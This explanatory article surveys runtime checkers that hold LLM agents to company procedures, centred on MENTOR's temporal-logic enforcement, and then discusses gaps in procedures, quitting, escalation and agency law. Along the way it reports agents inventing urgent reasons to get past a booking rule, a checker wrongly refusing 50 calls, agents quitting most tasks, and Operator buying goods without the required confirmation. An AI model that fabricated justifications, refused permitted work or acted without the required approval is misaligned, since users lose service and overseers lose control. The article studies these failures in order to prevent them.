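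Checking tool names and arguments isn't enough, because the right verdict depends on what has already happened and what can still happen. Suppose the manual allowed only one message to the employee per trip and required the agent to send the itinerary before finishing. A greeting at the start would break neither rule, but it would use up the only message and leave the agent no compliant way to finish. Anand and colleagues therefore count a call as *safe* only if a compliant way to complete the task still exists afterward.

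### Writing the travel manual as formulas

Software can apply this test only to rules with an exact meaning. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) adds operators about time to ordinary logic. The travel manual needs three of them:

- $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ ("globally") means that $\varphi$ is true now and at every later step.
- $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") means that $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step before the run ends.
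- $\varphi\ \mathbf{W}\ \psi$ ("weak until") means that $\varphi$ stays true until $\psi$ becomes true. If $\psi$ never becomes true, $\varphi$ stays true to the end.

The symbols $\neg$, $\lor$ and $\rightarrow$ mean "not", "or" and "if … then".

For a given route, let "check" mean that the agent checks the distance, and let "train" and "flight" mean that it tries to book one. The rule about checking first becomes

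$$\neg(\text{train}\lor\text{flight})\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{check}.$$

An agent that never checks the distance can therefore never book. If "short" means that the check returned less than 500 km, the ban on short flights is

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{short}\rightarrow\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{flight}).$$

The remaining formula is the obligation to complete the booking:

$$\mathbf{F}(\text{train confirmed}\lor\text{flight confirmed}).$$

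A booking attempt that the airline rejects doesn't satisfy this formula. Until a booking succeeds, the obligation is an *open duty*. If employees may cancel a request halfway through, the formula has to list cancellation as another way to satisfy it, or the agent will still be required to make the booking after the employee cancels.

The formulas apply to each route separately. A distance check for Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal, and a short distance on one route doesn't ban flights on the others.

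### The Toronto to Chicago trip, call by call

MENTOR, the checker that Anand and colleagues released in October 2026, uses these formulas along with a condition on business-class bookings. In their version of the Chicago trip, the agent makes several mistakes before it books the right seat:

| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book a train | Refused | No distance check for this route yet |
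| Book a flight | Refused | No distance check for this route yet |
| Check the distance | Allowed, returns 700 km | The first rule requires it |
| Book a business-class flight | Refused | The request gives no urgent reason |
| Book an economy flight | Allowed, airline confirms | The distance is over 500 km and the seat is economy |
| `done` | Allowed | No duty is open |

If the agent had called `done` right after the distance check, MENTOR would have blocked the call because the agent still had to make the booking. If the check had returned 450 km, MENTOR would have blocked every flight on that route, leaving the train as the only way to finish.

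### How MENTOR translates a manual

Someone has to produce the formulas before the checker can use them. MENTOR does this once per manual, with three model agents and an ordinary program:

1. A *translator* reads the manual and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the formulas and conditions.
2. An *evaluator* writes example traces and labels each one as compliant or not according to the manual.
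3. The program applies the formulas to the traces and reports every disagreement with the labels.
4. The translator revises the formulas or disputes a label, quoting the manual in its support. The evaluator reviews the dispute.
5. An *orchestrator* settles whatever remains, again by consulting the manual.

The loop ends when the formulas and labels agree or after a maximum number of rounds. For the travel manual, the evaluator might write a trace that books a flight after a 450 km result and label it non-compliant. If the translator had left out the ban on short flights, the program would find the disagreement.

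Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for this translation step, on a subscription that costs $100 a month. The choice of model made a large difference. They tested rules written by different models on a set of office tasks, using the same kind of checker and the same agent, which ran Qwen3, a small open-weight model. The agent succeeded three times in a row on 64% of the tasks with rules from Claude Opus 5 and 68% with rules from GPT-5.5, but only 34% with rules from Claude Sonnet or Qwen3.8.

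### Unsafe calls and progressing calls

MENTOR then turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment. The agent moves by choosing a tool, and the environment moves by choosing the result. Each position in the game records what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For the travel manual, the main positions are:

- *At the start*: no booking until a distance check, and a booking is due.
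- *After a result of at least 500 km*: a booking is due.
- *After a shorter result*: no flights, and a booking is due.
- *After a confirmed booking*: nothing is due.

A call that breaks a rule puts the agent in a losing position, from which no compliant run can continue. Calling `done` wins only when no duty is open.

Treating the problem as a game accounts for results the agent doesn't control. For example, the agent can't plan to fly on the assumption that the distance check will return 700 km. An algorithm works backwards through the positions and marks two groups of tools at each one. *Unsafe* tools break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable. *Progressing* tools bring an open duty closer to completion. At the start, both booking tools and `done` are unsafe, and the distance check is progressing.

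Many calls belong to neither group. After the 700 km result, for example, the agent may check the distance again, which is unnecessary but harmless. MENTOR runs such calls and reminds the agent what it still has to do. The agent therefore has much more freedom than it would in a workflow. It can compare seats or look up the meeting address in any order, as long as it eventually makes a permitted booking.

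### Checking arguments and reading free text

The game deals only with tools, so after the 700 km result `book_flight` counts as progressing whichever cabin the agent names. MENTOR checks the arguments against separate conditions. For business class, the condition is

$$\text{class}=\text{business}\ \rightarrow\ B_{x,y},$$

where $B_{x,y}$ is true only if the history shows both an urgent reason and a full economy cabin on the route from $x$ to $y$. For the Chicago trip, $B_{x,y}$ is false. An SMT solver, the kind of program that Progent uses to compare policies, can then search for argument values that do satisfy the conditions, and it finds the same flight in economy.

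These conditions matter outside travel too. Anand and colleagues looked at hospital registration tasks from *SOP-Bench*, in which the agent should look up a patient's insurance and pass the result to the registration tool. Without checks, a Qwen3 agent passed values that contradicted its own lookups in 68% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes. With MENTOR, this never happened in a successful run, because one of the conditions requires the values to match.

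A solver can't read an email, however. Before the first tool call, a model called the *labeler* turns the employee's request into a structured record:

`request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class=business, urgent=false)`

The record starts the duty to book this route and establishes that the employee gave no urgent reason. The labeler also reads results in ordinary text and gives each one a label from a short list, such as "500 km or more", or no label.

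The rest of the checker depends on these labels. In one domain, the Qwen3 agent succeeded three times in a row on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labeling, but on only 2% to 7% with five open-weight labelers that had no special training. A small model that the researchers trained on GPT-4.1's labels recovered most of the loss in that domain, reaching 68%. On the retail tasks, the choice of labeler made little difference. GPT-4.1 cost 0.3 to 1.2 US cents per task.

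### Advice and altered probabilities

MENTOR can deliver its verdicts in two ways. One is the *prompt shield*, which adds text to what the agent reads next. When it refuses a call, it returns the sentence of the manual that the call would break and a complete call that would be allowed. After the premature train booking, for instance, the agent reads that it must check the distance before any booking and sees the exact call for doing so.

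The *token shield* also changes the probabilities from which the model draws its next token. If $p(\tau)$ is the model's probability for token $\tau$, the new value before rescaling is

$$\tilde p(\tau)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \tau \text{ leads only to unsafe calls,}\\ p(\tau)+\eta b_\tau & \text{if } \tau \text{ continues a progressing call,}\\ p(\tau) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the boost and was 0.5 in the experiments. The counter $b_\tau$ starts at 1 and increases each time the agent makes a different call.

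Suppose that at the start of the trip a model gives `book_flight` a 60% chance, a seat search 30% and the distance check 10%, and that each name is one token. The value for `book_flight` drops to 0, the seat search stays at 0.3 and the distance check rises to $0.1+0.5=0.6$. After rescaling, the distance check has about a 67% chance. If the agent searches for seats anyway and the model's own probabilities don't change, the counter goes to 2 and that chance rises to about 79%.

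MENTOR still checks the finished tool call, because the token shield restricts each argument separately and two individually acceptable values can form a forbidden combination. The token shield also needs access to the model's probabilities, which most commercial providers don't offer in full, and developers have to adapt it to each model's tool-call format.

### Results by model and domain

The researchers tested MENTOR on four domains from their earlier benchmark, MANTRA. "Operations" covers office tasks such as installing software, "Sneaky Sasquatch" includes treating patients with suitable food, and the retail and airline domains are adaptations of customer-service tasks. The table shows Pass^5 in per cent, first without a checker and then with MENTOR's prompt shield:

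| Model | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62 → 77 | 49 → 63 | 21 → 40 | 34 → 61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 → 72 | 58 → 72 | 23 → 26 | 55 → 64 |
| Qwen3.6 | 62 → 72 | 56 → 65 | 39 → 40 | 50 → 64 |
| Gemma 4 | 55 → 77 | 42 → 79 | 18 → 25 | 41 → 66 |
| Qwen3 | 28 → 64 | 44 → 77 | 16 → 28 | 32 → 57 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 5 → 18 | 34 → 36 |

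Every score rose, but some of the gains are too small to mean much. Each domain has only 43 to 57 tasks, and most of the standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points. Claude Haiku's 3-point gain on retail could easily be chance, while Gemma 4's 37-point gain on Sneaky Sasquatch is too large to be easily explained that way. Gemma 4 with MENTOR scored higher in every domain than either commercial model without it, though its lead over Claude Haiku on retail was only 2 points. Both commercial models are small, and the researchers didn't test any leading models as agents.

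The paper's tables contain different results for some of the open-weight models. The main table lists a Pass^5 of 21% for Qwen3.6 on retail without a checker, while another table lists the 39% shown above. With the lower figure, the gain from the checker would be around 20 points instead of 1.

The gains were larger on *SOPBench*. Without a checker, Llama 3.1 completed no bank or healthcare task five times in a row. With the prompt shield, it did so on 76% of the bank tasks and 85% of the healthcare tasks. Qwen3.6 improved from 82% to 90% on the bank tasks and from 87% to 92% on the healthcare tasks.

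Anand and colleagues also compared MENTOR with three other checkers on the MANTRA domains. Each rule in *AgentSpec* (2025) has a trigger, some conditions and a response. For example, a rule could be triggered by a payment, apply only if the amount is above some limit, and respond by asking the user to confirm. Progent uses rules about the arguments of calls, and a model can revise these rules during the task. DynaGuard has a specially trained model judge each call.

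The middle column below gives the single-run success rate, averaged over the four open-weight models and four domains. The last column gives the Pass^5 result for Gemma 4 on the Operations tasks, from the paper's main table.

| Checker | Average success in a single run | Pass^5, Gemma 4 on Operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 51% |
| AgentSpec | 50.5% | 62% |
| Progent | 46.4% | 47% |
| DynaGuard | 36.4% | 28% |
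| MENTOR, prompt shield | 65.1% | 72% |
| MENTOR, token shield | 62.6% | 57% |

On retail, Gemma 4's Pass^5 was 16% without a checker and 19% to 21% with the three alternatives. With MENTOR's prompt shield, it was 25% to 40%, depending on which of the paper's tables is used.

MENTOR's translation loop generated the rules that AgentSpec used in the comparison. In a further test on held-out tasks, Pass^5 averaged 32% with no checker, 33% with AgentSpec using these rules, and 47% with MENTOR. With rules generated by its own method, AgentSpec averaged 32%. The translation loop alone therefore doesn't explain MENTOR's lead. AgentSpec did score higher than MENTOR in some cases, such as 77% to 70% with Qwen3.6 on the Operations tasks.

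### Why a refusal alone can leave an agent stuck

Agents succeeded less often with DynaGuard than with no checker, and the traces suggest this was because it wrongly refused calls. In one airline task, Gemma 4 had to book a flight from Raleigh–Durham to Boise. DynaGuard refused 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it said the agent first needed the user's confirmation. The manual requires confirmation only for certain actions, so DynaGuard was wrong. It was also shown only the calls that had run, not the ones it had refused, so it kept giving the same explanation. The agent cycled through the same three calls until it ran out of steps.

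A correct refusal can cause the same trouble. In another task, a user with no urgent reason asks for business class on a short flight, and the agent should book economy instead. AgentSpec refused the business-class call in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and five runs ended with no flight. An agent that thought business class was the right answer may not know what to try next. An error that mentions only the missing urgent reason can even encourage the agent to make one up. MENTOR's reply instead proposes the same flight in economy.

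Other failures come from ignoring the agent's earlier steps. In an Operations task, the agent must look up the software's risk tier and scan it for vulnerabilities before installing it, so whether the installation should be allowed changes during the task. Progent's model could have rewritten the rules after the scan, but across all runs in this domain, only one call changed from refused to allowed.

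Good advice doesn't help an agent that ignores it. In one Sneaky Sasquatch task, Llama 3.1 tried to give a patient milk without checking the inventory. MENTOR rejected the call and supplied the inventory check, but the agent repeated the milk call, tried other things and never treated the patient. With the token shield, it couldn't write the milk call at that point, so it checked the inventory, found cheese and gave the patient that instead. Across the four MANTRA domains, Llama 3.1's Pass^5 was 12 to 33 points higher with the token shield than with the prompt shield. The prompt shield was better for Qwen3.6, and also for Llama 3.1 on the *SOPBench* tasks.

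Elkoussy and Perez found agents much less stubborn when they used temporal rules to check calls as agents made them. Their milder checker refused a call that broke a rule and gave a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. Compliance improved for five of seven models, and agents rarely insisted on a refused call. A stricter version ended the run after three violations of the same rule. It was the worst option for four of the seven models, because an agent can't correct itself after its run has ended. Elkoussy and Perez tested mostly larger models than Anand and colleagues did, and gave them simple arithmetic tools, which may explain the difference.

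Their checker also couldn't enforce "eventually" rules. A partial trace never breaks such a rule, since the required step might still come, so they scored those rules only after the run. MENTOR can act on them before the run ends because it treats `done` as a call it may refuse.

### Other ways to check steps at runtime

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the model is still generating it. Developers write rules with words such as "before" and "after". One example rule, for a shop, allows the agent to open an order only after it has found the customer by email, and only if that customer owns the order. Agent-C can look up the owner in the shop's records, so it doesn't depend on the agent having asked who owns the order.

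A solver tests whether the trace would still satisfy the rules with the new call added. If it wouldn't, Agent-C rewinds the model to before the tool's name and has it generate another call. It can't rewind commercial models, so it resends the whole prompt. If repeated attempts fail, the agent receives an error message in place of the call.

On τ-bench, Agent-C raised the share of runs that conformed to the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Its design guarantees full conformance for any rule written in its language. The effect on completed tasks is more informative, because a checker could reach full conformance by refusing everything. Claude completed 75.2% of tasks within the rules, up from 71.8%, and GPT-5 completed 70.6%, up from 66.1%. Enforcing the rules therefore didn't hinder the models on balance, though they still left about 25% and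 29% of tasks unfinished, respectively.

Checks on tool calls can't catch every violation in customer service, because an agent can also break a procedure by what it tells the customer. A phone company's manual might require the agent to have the customer restart the phone and report the result before the agent suggests anything else, and none of this involves a tool that changes a record. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) proves that an ideal verifier with binding decisions keeps a run compliant if and only if it checks the agent at every point where the agent could first depart from the procedure. MENTOR reads only tool calls, so Anand and colleagues accept that it doesn't suit settings where the agent has to talk to people.

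PolicyGuide turns the policy into a graph of steps. Each time the customer writes, a language model reads the conversation, identifies which steps the agent has completed and gives it the next one. Ordinary code stores the agent's position in the graph, so the position doesn't depend on the model's memory. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks that succeeded four times in a row rose from 19% to 61% in telecom support and from 46% to 62% for an airline, but only from 60% to 61% in retail. The larger gain in telecom is consistent with its policy, where more than half of the requirements concern the order of steps, compared with under 5% in the other two.

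The researchers also tried giving GPT-5.4 the same graph in its prompt with no outside verifier. This setup scored 33% on a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, compared with 68% for the full system and 25% for the agent alone. The formal procedure helped much more when an outside verifier, rather than the agent, kept track of it.

PolicyGuide is less strict than MENTOR. A model judges whether each step is complete, so its verdicts can be wrong or vary between runs. PolicyGuide also stops only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so the call succeeds if the agent immediately repeats it.

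*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) describes ToolGuard, which translates a policy document into code attached to each tool, and presents its results as preliminary. When Kang and colleagues ran ToolGuard's airline code with GPT-5.4, the share of tasks that succeeded four times in a row rose from 46% to 52%. All of the improvement came from requests that the agent should have refused. The rate stayed at 19% on requests that the agent should have carried out, as one would expect, because the code can only block actions.

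Several other systems from 2026 also apply fixed rules without a model's judgement. Anand and colleagues report that Mondl, Maisel and Brock use a model to extract the rules from an agent's instructions, an approach known as policy-as-code, while Palumbo and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues rely on rules that people write. Palumbo's system, PCAS, states its rules as queries in Datalog, a logic-based language for databases. Kang and colleagues credit it with tracking the order of events but think it reduces conversations to simple facts or keywords. Anand and colleagues similarly criticize all of these systems because fixed rules can't interpret a result written in ordinary language. Their MENTOR labeler addresses this problem but relies on a model's judgement again.

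### What the formulas guarantee

MENTOR calculates whether to refuse a step from the formulas, labels and tool results. If those are correct, nothing the agent writes can make the checker allow a booking before a distance check.

The guarantee for duties is weaker. MENTOR can block the agent from finishing, but it can't make the agent book a train. In the MANTRA experiments, it also stopped rejecting `done` after 25 tool calls so that stuck agents could end their runs. The checker therefore strongly encouraged an eventual booking but didn't enforce it.

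Nothing proves that the formulas mean the same as the manual. Under the formula above for "Check the distance before any booking", one check covers any number of bookings on that route, but a travel manager might have meant a fresh check each time. The formula also treats Chicago to Toronto as a different route from Toronto to Chicago, so an agent booking a return flight has to check the same distance twice, which the manager probably didn't mean. The six-call trip in the table satisfies all of these readings, so checking it wouldn't expose the differences.

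Testing on generated traces catches some of these errors, but the model that writes the traces and the model that translates the manual may misread the same sentence in the same way. Anand and colleagues describe agreement between the two as some evidence of consistency, not proof. They add that people also find the translation hard, citing experiments in which even experts struggled with temporal logic.

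The benchmark results share some of this uncertainty. The research group that built MENTOR also built MANTRA, whose checks also come from models that turned manuals into formal rules. Both could rely on a reading that the manual's author would reject. The gains on *SOPBench* are reassuring because a different group wrote that benchmark.

A company can reduce the risk by asking someone who knows the manual to review the rules. MENTOR stores the original sentence with each rule and quotes that sentence whenever it blocks a call, so a manager who sees a strange refusal can find the faulty translation. If the translator skipped a sentence, the omission is harder to notice because it never causes a refusal.

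## Cases the procedure does not cover

A company can translate its travel manual into formulas perfectly and still face situations that the manual's author never considered. Suppose an employee has a meeting 400 km away at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the travel-booking agent has booked a Monday evening train. At 6 p.m. on Monday, the railway cancels the train, and the next one arrives at 10:30 a.m. on Tuesday, too late for the meeting. A flight that night costs $180, but the manual bans flights under 500 km. An overnight coach costs $60, and the manual has no rule about coaches.

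A formal checker wouldn't help much here, because the formula for the duty to book requires a confirmed train or flight, and the railway did confirm the train before cancelling it. The checker would let the agent finish even though the employee is still at home. The agent could refuse to go further, escalate to a person, work out the manual's purpose and act on it, or reason from more general norms about what it owes the people involved.

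### Incomplete contracts and incomplete manuals

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every possible situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and each extra clause takes time to write. In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI. Kolt (2026) cites them in *Governing AI Agents* for the view that an agent's authority resembles a relational contract, in which the parties expect to settle some details as they go.

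Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from the fact that people manage well with incomplete contracts. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room walks around a vase in the way, although the contract contains nothing about vases. Law and custom supply *implied terms* that fill the gap. A robot like the one in Turner's vase example is guided only by its reward, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can connect a written instruction with the norms around it, as people do.

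A rulebook leaves out situations, just as a stated goal leaves out things people care about. Even ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the train is running or the employee is ill, can combine in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways, and most combinations are too rare to be worth a rule. If cancelled trains cost a company $150 every other year, and agreeing on a rule would take $500 of people's time, the company is right not to write one.

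Some gaps are deliberate. Kolt notes that a principal may leave instructions vague because the agent will be better able to decide when the case arises.

### How people use procedures

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system had a plan for each copying job and used what the machine could detect, such as a pressed button, to infer which step the users had reached. When users misunderstood an instruction, the system often failed to detect this and continued as though they were following the plan. Suchman concluded that people use plans as resources when responding to circumstances, and that plans don't determine each action. For example, someone about to canoe through rapids may plan a route carefully but rely on skill once in the water.

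Safety researchers have a similar debate about procedures in dangerous work. Sidney Dekker contrasted two models in 2003. In one, a procedure is the safest known way to do a job, and accidents happen when people depart from it. In the other, a procedure is a resource, and safety depends on how well people judge when and how to adapt it. Workers can then fail by sticking to a procedure that doesn't fit or by adapting it badly. Andrew Hale and David Borys reviewed the research on both models in 2013 and drew on each to recommend that companies keep rules but constantly monitor and revise them, involving the people who follow them.

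In a *work-to-rule*, employees protest by following every regulation to the letter instead of adapting it to the situation, and the work slows down or stops. The political scientist James Scott describes Paris taxi drivers who brought traffic to a halt by obeying the whole traffic code. Protesting workers presumably pick the most obstructive reading of each rule, so this shows only that literal compliance *can* stop an organisation. But a strict checker requires literal compliance from an agent all the time, even though the agent is not protesting.

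Procedures have the same gaps when software agents follow them, because the gaps come from the rules and the world rather than the reader. It is less clear that agents have the skill to adapt the rules. A language model's training text includes many accounts of cancelled trains, but the model may know little about this company, and agents in the travel experiments adapted the business-class rule by inventing urgent reasons. An agent may also repeat the same misjudgment on every trip until somebody notices, whereas an employee's misjudgment affects one trip. But Hale and Borys's advice may be easier to follow with agents, since a harness can log every case in which no rule applied, while workers often keep their workarounds to themselves.

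### Refusing and quitting

Refusing is the simplest response. The agent tells the employee that it can't find a permitted way to arrive on time, and stops. This avoids booking a forbidden flight, but the employee misses the meeting even though a $60 coach was available.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents become safer when they can quit. It uses ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools, so no real money or data is at risk. The 144 tasks have harmless but vague instructions, and the simulator sets up situations in which a careless guess would do damage. In one example, a user asks the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, and the note contains two addresses.

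Each of 12 models did the tasks under three prompts:

- The *baseline* prompt didn't mention quitting.
- The *simple quit* prompt told the agent that it could stop at any time.
- The *specified quit* prompt told the agent that it must stop if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action, or if it lacked the information to act safely. It also told the agent not to quit if a safe action was available or if it could safely find out more first.

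A researcher who didn't know about ToolEmu wrote the specified version, so that the prompt wouldn't be fitted to the test. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. These are some of the results for the baseline and specified quit prompts:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks the agent quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
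| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 8% |

Across all 12 models, the specified prompt raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. For the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. The simple prompt raised safety by only 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act", which permission to stop doesn't overcome alone. In their Bitcoin example, the agent with the simple prompt recognised that the note was ambiguous but still sent the money to the first address.

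Part of the safety gain comes from the scoring, which gives full marks to an agent that makes no risky tool call. The small loss of helpfulness is more surprising, since Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of its tasks and was judged almost as helpful as before. Bonagiri and colleagues think agents mostly quit tasks they would have got wrong anyway, which fits the low baseline scores. But every task was designed to be vague and risky, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same prompt would make an agent give up on a clear request. This matters to companies because agents in the customer-service benchmarks already handed over many requests they should have handled.

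The results also depend on the model following an instruction. Lin and colleagues found that a warning about missing evidence made no clear difference to whether agents acted. The quit prompt may have worked better because it specified the situations and what to do in them, though the models and tasks also differed.

When the train is cancelled, the specified prompt wouldn't justify quitting at once, because the agent can search for other trains and coaches without risk. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse response and suggest that agents should also learn to ask for clarification or permission.

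### When to ask a person

When the agent escalates, it sends the travel manager the arrival times and prices of the coach, the flight and the morning train, and asks which to book. The manager, unlike the agent, can make an exception to the flight ban. But at 6 p.m. the manager may have gone home, and the last seat on the coach may sell while the agent waits.

A rough rule is to ask when a wrong choice would cost more, on average, than the question. If $p$ is the chance that the agent chooses wrongly, $L$ the cost of a wrong choice and $c$ the cost of asking, including the delay, then the agent should ask when

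$$pL>c.$$

An agent should ask before acting when the expected loss from being wrong is greater than the cost of asking. As a made-up example, suppose the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong and asking costs $15. If a $60 coach ticket is refundable for a $10 fee, the expected loss is $2, so the agent should book it. If a $180 flight is nonrefundable, the expected loss is $36, so the agent should ask. This rule assumes that somebody will answer and that the answer will be right, which becomes less likely as people tire of approval requests.

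*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) distinguishes asking for clarification when the user gives the task from asking for confirmation before a particular action. Early clarification would help with the train, because the agent could ask when booking what to do about a cancellation. Confirmation is only useful if the agent asks for it. OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, was supposed to ask before any significant action, but a *Washington Post* reporter found that it had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him.

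### Falling back on the purpose

Human agents, such as employees and lawyers, can't ask about everything either, so the law lets them fill some gaps. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* summarises US agency law as giving an agent authority for acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The agent has to reasonably infer what the principal wants.

Desai and Riedl give the example of a manager who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and then takes a phone call. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had *implied authority* to do this, which depends on whether the assistant could reasonably believe the manager had consented. The manager had stressed urgency and set no budget.

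By the same reasoning, the travel-booking agent could probably book the coach, because it is cheap, it gets the employee to the meeting, and nobody has ruled it out. But the manual forbids the flight, and agents must follow lawful instructions. Kolt notes that a reasonable interpretation can sometimes mean departing from an explicit instruction, but a human agent who did so would have to be fairly sure of what the principal wanted.

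The travel-booking agent can't be sure whether the ban applies when there is no train, because the manual doesn't give a reason for it. If the company wants to save money, a $180 flight may be better than a missed meeting. If it wants to cut emissions, the flight pollutes just as much whether or not there is a train. Adding one sentence to the manual explaining the ban would settle more cases than adding several new rules. But an agent that may override a rule whenever it thinks the purpose allows can justify breaking almost any rule, so it seems safer to let the agent use the purpose only to choose among options that no rule forbids.

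Kolt adds that an agent's duty of loyalty prevents it from exploiting gaps in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party, unless the principal consents. That raises the question of whose purpose the agent serves. Desai and Riedl discuss OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under the February 2025 version, a model follows the platform's instructions first, then the developer's and then the user's. In one of its examples, a shop's assistant declines to sell a customer a competitor's product. If a travel agency supplied the booking agent, the agency's instructions could similarly favour hotels that pay it a commission. Desai and Riedl therefore want developers to train models to be loyal to users as well as helpful.

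The September 2025 version of the *Model Spec* added rules on the scope of an agent's autonomy. For long or high-stakes tasks, the assistant and the user may need to agree on a scope that sets out which subgoals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The scope must also include a time or condition at which the assistant stops unless the user renews the scope. The assistant should follow the spirit of the agreement, not look for loopholes, and seek approval if something unforeseen might take it outside the scope. These rules resemble agency law, but they describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave and don't guarantee that they will.

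Desai and Riedl warn against applying agency law directly to software. The law controls human agents partly through the threat of dismissal and lawsuits, which doesn't work on a program. Treating software as a legal agent could also help companies avoid blame. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a price that the airline didn't want to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline liable. Desai and Riedl instead use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent.

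### Reasoning from norms

An agent could also work from general norms and let the more important ones win when they conflict. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues describe a system that separates this reasoning from the agent's pursuit of its goal. GRACE has three parts:

1. The *moral module* applies formal rules to the situation and derives the types of action that are permissible.
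2. The *decision-making module*, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action that serves its goal and fits one of those types.
3. The *guard* checks the action and blocks it if it fits none of them.

A rule in the moral module links a fact to a type of action the fact supports, and a ranking determines which rule applies when rules conflict. A human adviser can add rules after seeing a case go wrong. Jahn and colleagues focus on ethics but note that the same design could handle company policies.

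They illustrate it with an imaginary AI therapist. At first, its rules are to protect sensitive data and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive data, so the system permits only actions that protect it, and the therapist does nothing. The adviser responds that the therapist should have reported the risk, and the moral module adds a rule, ranked above privacy, to report foreseeable harm.

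If the patient writes the same message but adds a request not to intervene, the rules support both reporting the risk and respecting the request, and nothing ranks one above the other. GRACE permits both and leaves the choice to the decision-making module, which can estimate how likely the patient is to go through with it.

For the cancelled train, the rules might be to avoid flying on short trips and to get employees to their meetings on time. The coach satisfies both. If the coach is full, the rules conflict, and unless the company has ranked them, the agent may choose the flight. GRACE therefore leaves the hardest decisions to the component it was built to constrain. A company could change this by making the system escalate every conflict the ranking doesn't resolve.

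Learning from cases also means somebody has to suffer the first mistake. A missed meeting is tolerable if it leads to a better travel rule, but a therapist can't learn about suicide risk that way. Jahn and colleagues mention two small prototypes and are still planning a full evaluation, so there is no evidence yet of how well the design works in practice.

### Authorising a region of actions in advance

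The company can let the agent fill minor gaps and escalate the rest, as long as it decides in advance which gaps count as minor. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) call the set of actions authorised in advance a *delegation envelope*. They propose deriving it through *intent compilation*, which turns a loosely worded request into four written "contracts" covering the task, the evidence the agent may rely on, the methods it may use and who has authority over what.

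If $\sigma$, $\epsilon$, $\pi$ and $\iota$ are the conditions that these contracts place on an action $a$, and $A$ is the set of available actions, the envelope is

$$D=\{a\in A:\sigma(a)\land\epsilon(a)\land\pi(a)\land\iota(a)\}.$$

The agent acts by itself inside the envelope, asks for approval at the boundary, and either escalates or does nothing outside it. In Armesto and Kolb's travel example, the agent has to rebook a trip because someone moved a meeting. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the new fare is at most $200 higher. It can hold a fare while it waits for approval, and it releases the hold if the escalation fails.

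A company could set up a similar envelope for cancelled trains:

| Action | Response |
|---|---|
| Search for other trains and coaches | Act |
| Book a refundable coach for up to $100 that arrives before the meeting | Act, and tell the employee |
| Book a suitable coach for $110 | Ask the travel manager |
| Book a flight under 500 km | Escalate, holding a coach seat in the meantime |

With this envelope, the agent books the $60 coach within a minute of the cancellation. The employee can still ask the manager for the flight. If the coach were full, the agent would have to escalate, and the employee might miss the meeting if nobody answered.

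The agent often can't be certain that an action meets all four conditions, for example because it isn't clear from the coach company's website whether the ticket is refundable. Armesto and Kolb therefore define a version in which the probability that the conditions hold must reach a threshold $\alpha(R(a))$, where $R(a)$ measures how serious the action is. An agent that is 95% sure might be allowed to book a coach if the threshold for that is 90%, but not to change an international itinerary if the threshold is 99%. This is sensible only if the probabilities are roughly right, and the definition doesn't provide a way to obtain them.

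Several permitted actions can also add up to one that the company wouldn't permit. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a person who may draft and approve payments, but may not approve a payment they drafted. The travel-booking agent would similarly need a limit on total spending, or it could book a refundable seat on every coach that evening.

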